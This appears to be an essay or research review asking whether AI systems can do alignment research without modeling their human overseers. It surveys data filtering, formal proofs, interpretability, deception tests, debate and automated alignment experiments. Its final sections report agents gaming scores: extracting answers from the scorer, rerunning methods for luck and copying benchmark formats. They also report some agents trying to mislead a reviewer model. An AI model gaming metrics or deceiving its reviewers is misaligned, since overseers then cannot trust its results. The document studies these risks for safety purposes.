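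Researchers have also had some success with probes for deception, more than Garrabrant expected. They usually train these probes on known lies, often ones they told the model to tell, and the probes can then detect similar lies. But a model that lies may represent its own statement as false, which a probe can detect, whereas the report with the failure on page 31 contains no false statements. To train a probe for that kind of manipulation, researchers would need many correctly labeled examples, and they can't correctly label the cases that fooled them. The evidence supports Garrabrant's claim that the distinction is harder to draw than the one between physics and people, but it doesn't support giving up on it.

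But his argument also has a weakness. An AI that had never learned about people might represent its overseer as an unknown process that accepts some outputs and rejects others, and learn to predict that process. This would be a model of the overseer, even though it contained nothing resembling a concept of a person. A monitor trained to recognize human concepts in ordinary language models might miss it.

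### Removing a subject from the training data

The most direct way to keep an AI from modeling people would be to leave information about them out of its training data. Researchers have tried this with other subjects, and it can work well.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They listed terms that suggest the topic and removed the 8.42 percent of pretraining documents that contained at least two of them. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On a test that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no noticeable knowledge of unrelated subjects.

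The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

But the filtered models could still use the missing facts if someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI, and the models answered them well when each came with a summary of a relevant paper. This partly supports Shah's objection that a far more capable AI could learn about people quickly once it had a reason to. The support is limited because these models had read plenty of ordinary biology and could understand the summaries. An AI that had never encountered people might find a reviewer's comments much harder to interpret, at least at first.

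Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is a harder test because the two subjects overlap. They removed only the medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened its predictions much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology. Filtering also worked better on larger models, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might be able to learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

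The behaviorist genie needs to notice when a problem concerns a mind, and one of their results bears on whether it could. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and the ones trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. So an AI that knew little about people might still learn to stop when a question was about them. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, an AI might recognize that a question is about people but be unable to tell whether it is dangerous.

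A more forceful method is to train a network against a subject instead of just leaving it out of the training data. *DETER* (2026) describes doing this with medicine during pretraining. Restricting the method to medical words reduced the damage to the model's knowledge of biology but made the suppression easier to undo. The largest model tested had only about a billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

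### Why people are harder to remove than medicine

Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable experiment that filtered out knowledge of people. One reason is that it would be hard to decide what to filter. Dangerous technical subjects have their own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognize them. Anthropic built one for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of this text a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct. A smaller version, which needs little enough compute to scan a whole pretraining collection, scored 0.94.

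Text about people can't be cleanly separated from other text. A mathematics textbook that spends three pages on one step contains information about what readers find difficult. A bug report reveals what a programmer expected, and a recipe that includes the line "don't worry if it looks wrong" reveals what cooks worry about.

Suppose a filter finds 95 percent of its target text in a collection of 500 billion tokens. If 1 percent of the collection is about a dangerous area of biology, the filter misses 250 million tokens of that text, less than O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to restore the knowledge, and leaves 99 percent of the collection intact. If instead 80 percent of the collection contains useful information about people, the same filter misses 20 billion tokens and leaves less than a quarter of the collection, a sixth of which is still informative about people. These percentages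 are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

Models can also learn from very small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Remarks about what somebody thought or wanted are far more common than such phrases.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. Their hypothesis suggests that knowledge of people in general would be very hard to filter out, but that knowledge of particular overseers might not be. For example, developers could remove the published writing of the dozen people who will check an AI's research, along with most discussions of it. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest filtering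 out descriptions of how developers test and monitor AI systems, and they expect their results to extend to this. After either kind of filtering, an AI could still learn about its reviewers by working with them, but it would know less about them at the start.

Another obstacle is that knowledge of people may be hard to separate from the use of language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If someone says "It's cold in here" next to an open window, a listener needs some idea of what she wants in order to respond sensibly. An AI without this ability might misunderstand many of its instructions.

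The closest thing to an experiment on removing social knowledge from AI systems edited trained models rather than their training data. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected a model's scores on stories about false beliefs. From these, they excluded the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text and replaced the rest with average values. Changing as little as 0.001 percent of a model's parameters this way lowered its scores substantially, while changing random parameters did not.

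Altering these parameters probably isn't a way to delete theory of mind, because the altered models also became worse at repeating a text accurately, and most did worse on a general test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism these networks use to encode the positions of words in a text. A model that loses this information can't work out who saw what in a story, even if its ability to model people is intact. They found no parameters with the same effect in a model that doesn't use this mechanism.

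The way models develop provides better evidence that modeling people can be separated from other abilities. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the OLMo 2 models through pretraining. A model needed 12.5 percent of its training data before it did better than chance on questions about false beliefs, about 25 times as much as it needed for basic competence in language. So a network can learn grammar long before it shows this kind of theory of mind. But stopping training at that point would also prevent it from learning nearly everything else, and it might already have learned a lot about people that the test didn't measure.

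Developers could build a dataset from scratch instead of filtering an existing one. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual environments generated by a program, since these contain much less information about people than text and video do. An AI trained this way would lack most of what humans have written about science and the ability to take instructions in ordinary language. A company seems unlikely to choose this for its main product, as Christiano's comment predicted.

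### Whether such an AI could do alignment research

STEM AI was the only one of his eleven proposals that Hubinger ruled out for alignment work. He did so because it is supposed to be safe by not thinking about people at all, and that includes how to align AIs with them. He worried that it might even make things worse, since the technology it produced could make advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. The behaviorist genie has the further problem that it isn't supposed to model AI minds in detail either, and alignment researchers study those minds.

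An audience member at Garrabrant and Shah's discussion asked whether an AI could work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, without modeling humans. Garrabrant answered that having an AI think about agents in general was already scary, though less so than having it think about people. An AI that understood agents might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Shah agreed that developers who tried to keep an AI from modeling humans should probably forbid it from reasoning about agents too. That would rule out much theoretical alignment research that doesn't involve humans.

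An AI could learn about people even by studying neural networks, if those networks were trained on human text. Such networks contain human concepts, which the AI could learn by analyzing the networks' parts, much as it could by reading the text.

Hubinger's answer is still too strong if alignment research includes any problem that people can state in purely mathematical terms. For example, an AI could prove a limit on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly, and a program could check the proof. The AI wouldn't need to know what the network is for, or that anyone will read the result. But people would have to choose the theorem and decide whether it is relevant to safety, and that is often the hard part of alignment research.

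Hubinger and Garrabrant both imagined using the AI less directly, to develop technology for whole brain emulation. People could then run copies of human researchers at high speed and have them solve alignment. This plan is also part of Garrabrant's reply to Shah's worry about far more capable systems, since he wanted to use such an AI only until people had something better. When another participant, Steve Byrnes, asked for a second plausible example, Garrabrant couldn't give one for physics as we know it. He put the chance that AI without human models could save the world at "small but non-negligible", and Shah would have bet against it. If the plan worked, emulated humans would do the alignment research, and they would know a great deal about people.

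## Which kinds of alignment research need the least knowledge of people

Nobody can emulate a researcher's brain yet, so developers who want help with alignment research soon will have to get it from ordinary language models, which learn a lot about people in pretraining. But they can choose which research to give these models first. Knowing about its overseers helps an AI a great deal with some kinds of alignment research and hardly at all with others.

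### Four questions about a research area

Areas of alignment research can be sorted by whether they study people, whether a person supplies the training signal, whether the result has to convince a person, and whether a person has to choose the problem.

Research on human subjects teaches an AI about people in general, and a training signal from humans can also teach it which errors its own overseers make. If the AI has to convince someone of its result, it could use this knowledge to persuade them. An AI that chose its own research problems would also have to know what people care about, and someone would have to judge its choices. If a person chooses the problem, the AI can know less about people, but its research will only be as useful as the problem she picks.

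| Research area | Is the subject human? | Does a person supply the training signal? | Must the result convince a person? | Must a person choose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and theorem proving | No | No, a proof checker can | Only that the statement is the right one | Yes, the property to prove |
| Learning theory | No | Not for proofs a machine can check | Yes, that the assumptions fit real training | Yes, the question worth a theorem |
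| Mechanistic interpretability | Mostly no, though networks contain human concepts | Often no, experiments on the network can | Yes, if anyone is to rely on the explanation | Yes, the behavior to explain |
| Adversarial robustness | Rarely | Rarely, a successful attack is easy to score | Hardly, anyone can repeat the attack | Yes, what counts as a failure |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Yes | Usually, though AI judges can stand in | Yes | Yes, the questions and the judges |
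| Reward modeling | Yes | Yes | Partly, new ratings can test it | Yes, whose preferences count |
| Writing model specifications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, how the AI should behave |
| Tests for deception | Partly | Sometimes, known lies allow automatic scoring | Yes, that the test detects deception | Yes, which deceptions matter |

These answers describe typical projects, and particular ones may differ. Adversarial robustness needs little knowledge of people because its results are easy to check. If an AI finds an input that makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, it doesn't have to argue for its discovery, since anybody can enter the text and read the reply. Writing a specification needs the most. Researchers can train a model on a draft and see how it behaves, but they still have to decide whether they like the behavior.

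### Yudkowsky's exception for theorems

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could somehow save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He added that he wouldn't know how to build even this AI safely.

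He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People might then use self-play to train a fairly shallow AI, which might find the proof by memorizing a huge number of patterns and searching very widely. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view ruled it out.

Yudkowsky denied that helping to solve alignment has much in common with this task. In his example, the aliens have already said which theorem is worth proving, whereas in alignment somebody has to find a theorem that would make an AI safer and show that it applies to a real network. He also suspected that people prove theorems with some of the same abilities they use to deal with each other, so an AI that was good enough at mathematics might also be good at manipulation.

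AI systems have since become very good at the mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45 percent came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In September, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A timeline on Lean's website lists Google DeepMind's autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős.

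### What a proof checker removes and what it leaves

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against fixed rules, so a reader's weaknesses don't affect whether the proof passes. Lean would reject a gap that could fool the mathematician who rarely checked steps beginning with "clearly". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

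The measure of overseer modeling, I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*), makes this exact. Let *Q* be whether a proof is valid and *Y* the checker's verdict. If the checker works correctly, *Q* determines *Y*, so H(*Y*|*Q*) = 0. What an AI knows about people, *M*, can't remove uncertainty that isn't there, so

I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*) = H(*Y*|*Q*) − H(*Y*|*Q*,*M*) = 0

and even a perfect model of every mathematician alive would not help the AI get a bad proof accepted. The checker can have bugs, and Lean had a serious one in 2026, but exploiting a bug takes knowledge of software rather than of people.

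The checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, because the AI will prove it and the checker will accept the proof.

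A Lean expert would notice the zero at once, but some statements are far longer. The AI company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Seven mathematicians warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that formalizing everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

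People can also misunderstand which statement the computer checked. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap. In December, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. A separate report on the code says Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, but the papers also argue there are infinitely many.

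The safest arrangement is for people to write the statement and the AI to write only the proof. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), experts define a safety property, then an AI agent designs a protocol for getting separate computers to agree on the order of events and proves that the protocol has that property. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's tool also translates the problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it, and human mathematicians write the explanation afterwards. So the AI doesn't have to explain its theorems, as Yudkowsky wanted, but people have to check its translation.

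Formal methods also work on software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The main requirement for a compression program, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write such a line for "this model never deceives its user".

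A property that people can write down may not be the one they need. Suppose they ask for a network whose output never changes much when its input changes slightly. A network that gives the same answer to every question satisfies this but is useless. Similarly, Lean could check a calculation of how often an auditor inspects at least one bad action, but not the assumption that her choices are independent of which actions are bad. If an AI could predict when she inspects, that assumption would be false, even though the theorem would still be true.

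### Explaining the inside of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's parts produce its behavior. An AI can do much of this work without human feedback because it can experiment on the network. Suppose the AI thinks one feature in the network represents French. It can check whether the feature is active on French text and inactive on Spanish text, then amplify the feature and see whether the network starts writing French.

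*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on experiments of this kind, and the scores don't depend on whether an agent can write a convincing report. The agents get sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features people may be able to interpret. Across 20 tasks, the best agents came close to an expert at finding features that distinguish a concept from similar ones. They were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes, and remained well behind the expert overall.

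But people usually want an explanation they can understand, and scoring explanations requires human judgment again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes automated methods in which language models write explanations of a network's parts and then evaluate them. One way is to have another model use an explanation to predict when the part will be active. This favors accurate explanations, but an explanation that predicts well on ordinary text can still miss a rare case that matters for safety.

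Another way to judge an AI's explanation of a network is to compare it with one that experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that an agent seemed competitive by this standard, but its agreement with the experts hid deeper problems. Training an agent on such a score would also reward it for learning what interpretability researchers tend to write, which is knowledge of the people likely to review its work. The paper proposes a measure based on whether parts of the network function similarly, which needs no human-written explanation for comparison.

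*Mechanist* (2026) automates more of the process. One AI agent turns a user's request into hypotheses, another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks the conclusions. People don't need to be involved between the request and the result, but someone then has to decide what the result means, for example whether finding no feature for deception is a good reason to trust the model.

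### Designing a test for deception

An AI that tests another model for deception needs to understand that model more than it needs to understand its own overseers. In a simple test, the AI asks the model a factual question, then asks again while pressing it to give a false answer. If the answer changes, a program that has the right answer can count this as a lie without a reviewer's opinion.

Better tests involve more judgment. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, someone has to decide which behaviors to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret what it does. An AI designing a test might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Avoiding this takes a good understanding of the model being tested, which is a kind of theory of mind, though not of a human.

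*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much people still add by choosing the problem. In the experiment, an AI agent designed benchmarks for other research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. When the agent chose everything itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which was therefore too easy to be very useful. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written detailed instructions and selected the sources.

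This is decent evidence that people still help, but the comparison is imperfect. The agent worked alone only once, on a different subject, and each benchmark had just ten tasks. An agent could also produce a low-scoring benchmark by setting impossible tasks, so a low score doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Li and colleagues therefore had AI judges review the benchmarks, and in one case a judge found that files meant to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers.

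Tests for deception have to convince people because they may provide the only evidence of hidden misbehavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers would have recognized sabotage. If an AI had designed the test, it would have had to persuade them that they would.

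### Studying how people judge debates

Research on debate has to take people into account, because the method exists to help a human judge. Carlsmith suggests experiments in which one AI argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, to see which versions of debate lead a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes.

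These experiments can be scored objectively by how often the judges are right. An AI researcher could improve this score without persuading anyone that its method works. But to do that, it would learn which false arguments people accept and which true ones they reject, which is what I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*) measures. If the judges work in the same laboratory as the people who read its reports, the AI will have learned about its overseers from the experiment.

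Using AI judges in the early experiments would reduce this exposure, but it would also make the results less informative, because a rule that stops debaters from misleading a language model may not stop them from misleading a tired physicist. Research with an objective score may therefore still require knowledge of people.

### Research that people can judge only by thinking about it

Carlsmith divides research into work scored by a metric, normal science and conceptual research. These categories do not correspond to the areas in the table. For example, work on reducing how often a model flatters its user is scored by a metric, while the finding that models trained to write insecure code also become misaligned in other ways is normal science. People evaluating conceptual research have neither experiments nor proofs to rely on.

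Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people check it, not how much imagination it takes. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, because people could test its predictions. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, early proposals for debate, and overall strategies for making AI safe. Work can also move from one kind to another. Debate began as a theoretical proposal, and researchers can now run experiments on it.

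Persuading the reader matters most in conceptual research, because her opinion is the only test the work has to pass. A reviewer may accept a bad argument that a certain kind of AI will never scheme, and people may then act on it without any further test. If she accepts a bad method for reducing flattery, someone can still discover that it fails by measuring how much the model flatters.

In the transit example, where one design in ten was good, only 11 percent of those that passed review were good once the AI had learned to get 80 percent of the bad ones through. Suppose an experiment then catches nine in ten of the bad designs that the reviewers approved, and never rejects a good one. The probability that a design passing both checks is good is

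0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

So the experiment raises the figure from 11 to 56 percent, even though the reviewers are as easy to fool as before. This works only if the AI's knowledge of the reviewers doesn't help it with the experiment.

Combining separate results into a judgment about safety is conceptual too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* imagines ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Suppose people start with even odds, and each finding is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming as if it is. If the findings are independent, together they raise the odds that it isn't scheming to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), a probability of 99.9 percent. If all ten depend so heavily on one doubtful assumption that they count as a single finding, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 percent. People who mistakenly treat the findings as independent could therefore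 be far too confident that the AI is safe, even if every paper is right about its own experiment.

An AI that writes such an assessment has to persuade its readers about how the evidence fits together. If it has learned which assumptions they rarely question, its argument may rest on those assumptions, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, but he accepts that arguing for the MVP's safety is at least partly a conceptual project.

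### AI agents that already run alignment experiments

The best examples of automated alignment research so far have a metric. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the agents recover:

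(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80 percent, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best idea also worked on mathematics and programming problems that hadn't been used to develop it. But when the researchers tried another leading idea on a production model, results improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they didn't adapt the idea properly.

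The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

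None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to fix the environment. A program did the scoring, so the work needed no knowledge of the overseers. General knowledge of people may have helped, since the data concerned people's preferences between chatbot answers. The tricks are a warning that an AI can get past its overseers' precautions by searching for weaknesses in a metric, without predicting anything about the people who designed it.

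Chen and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to repair in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on a single chip. Its score was the geometric mean of how much of the gap to perfect behavior it closed on several benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average a third by ordinary arithmetic, but its geometric mean is

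(0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

This forced the agents to improve on every benchmark at once. For all ten failures, their best methods also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for methods that experienced safety researchers proposed. The comparison favors the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

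Chen and colleagues say that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. This is only partly true, because language models graded some of the benchmarks, and their idea of a good answer comes largely from people. The agents therefore needed some sense of what counts as honest or harmful, but did not need to know which errors their human overseers make. The title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the conclusion to failures that researchers already know how to measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported similar success in March with an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

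Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it created training data that copied the format of a benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that had to approve its plan. One agent wanted to use a banned kind of training example and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. None of the attempts to trick the reviewer produced a leading method.

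Although there are only eight of these cases, they matter to the argument about overseers because some agents tried to work out what the experiment's reviewer would accept, even though the task didn't require them to.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The score came from simulated conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. Sonnet 5 needed to know what the auditor would count as good conduct, but nothing about particular people at Anthropic. A model could learn to behave well only in conversations it recognizes as tests, so the experimenters rejected any method that made Opus 4.8 more aware of being tested.

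### Work that doesn't need the AI's human model

Yudkowsky's imagined theorem prover learns mathematics through self-play and may know nothing about people. The AI that proved zlib correct was a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs, and every agent in the Anthropic experiments was a version of Claude. A general language model still has its model of people when it works on a theorem. If the work doesn't involve people, training on it won't reward the AI for predicting them, and the AI has fewer readers to influence.

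A developer could reduce a prover's knowledge of people further by training it on mathematics alone, as in the STEM AI proposal, but some companies have reasons to train agents to understand people better. Li and colleagues argue that research agents still get their best results by working with people, so they train agents with simulated humans and use experts' standards to improve the agents' writing. This should make the agents better at working with researchers, and it also rewards them for anticipating how researchers will respond. Developers could use this training for agents that have to discuss their work and omit it for those that prove theorems or search for jailbreaks.
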